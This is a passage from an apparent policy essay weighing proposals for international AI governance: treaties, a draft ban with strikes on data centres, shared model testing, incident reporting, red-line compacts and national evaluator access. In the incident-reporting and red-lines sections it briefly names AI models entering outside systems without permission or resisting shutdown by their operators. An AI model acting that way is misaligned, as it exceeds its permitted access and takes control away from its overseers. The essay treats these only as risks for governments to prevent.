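| Leaving | No clause | 12 months, giving up large chip clusters | 4 months; agreement ends after 5 years | No advanced chip imports without certified rules |

Critics of the conditional treaty can point out that it gives great power to evaluators whose methods are immature. A model may get a worrying score without being dangerous, or a reassuring one only because the evaluators asked the wrong questions. Scholefield and colleagues accept that the science is young and rely on several kinds of audit instead of one test. This is a fair reply, since poor security or careless management gives a regulator reason to act whatever the model's score. But the reply doesn't settle what happens when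 all the audits are inconclusive.

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued against a ban because stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime" and might still fail. By November 2026, Altman and Brockman were writing that they would rather never build it than surrender human control. Scher and colleagues answer the surveillance objection by arguing that, without an agreement, superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world, which they consider a worse danger to freedom than inspections. Their argument is stronger for monitoring chips, which governments already track for export, than for monitoring researchers.

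The draft ban also has a legal weakness. It would permit cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres as a last resort, including in countries that never joined, citing the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. The Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments would deny that training a model is an armed attack. Members can agree not to retaliate against one another, but they can't make that commitment for non-members.

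Finke's plan postpones the hardest question, which is what the conditions should be. Companies could spend the five years preparing to race when the limits expired, and because the agreement ends by default, a government could end it by rejecting every set of conditions. Finke replies that nobody can write good conditions yet, and cites the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, in which governments committed to research before agreeing on specific cuts. Unlike that convention, the AI agreement would impose limits from the first day. The plan would be safer if the limits continued until the parties agreed to lift them, though fewer governments might sign.

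The institutions Belfield proposes depend on rewarding good behaviour with access to advanced chips. That incentive will weaken if China makes enough of its own. A frontier project run by the United States and its allies could also look to Beijing like an attempt to win the race. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the project's last phase and argues that each step can build on the one before. But leaving China until last is a serious risk because it has the second-largest share of computing power. The early steps are the most useful because a government can take them even if the later ones never happen.

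### Narrower routes

Governments could start by sharing tests. The British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Evaluators may get full access only to models from their own country, so Scholefield and colleagues expect that institutes will need to recognise each other's results. A short agreement on this could set out which tests count, how much access evaluators need and which findings they must pass on.

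Incident reporting is another modest step. The United States and China already have a channel for AI incidents, but they haven't said publicly which incidents it covers. They could agree to report, within a fixed number of days, any case in which a model enters an outside system without permission, even if it does no damage. Scholefield and colleagues think that reports of real harm could also build support for a treaty, since people often respond more readily to evidence than to forecasts.

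A compact on extreme risks would go further, though it would leave out most AI. Governments would agree on a few outcomes that none of them will allow, such as a model that gives novices substantial help with a pathogen or one that its operators can't shut down. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend agreeing on unacceptable risks before a crisis, and in September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. A list alone would change little, because each government could say that its companies' models were far from the agreed limits. The compact would need at least a named evaluator in each country and a duty to tell the other governments when a model exceeded a limit.

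The United States and China could begin with promises about their own conduct. Scher and colleagues suggest that each pledge not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on the other's power grids, hospitals and banks. Neither would have to open a data centre to inspectors, though a victim might struggle to prove who had broken the promise.

Governments can act fastest through national law. Belfield estimates that international rules need to focus on only five to ten companies, so laws in two or three places could cover most frontier training. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk assessors'. A legislature could require the same of every frontier developer and have the evaluators report to a regulator. Other governments would still have to trust that regulator's findings unless it let their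 inspectors in as well.
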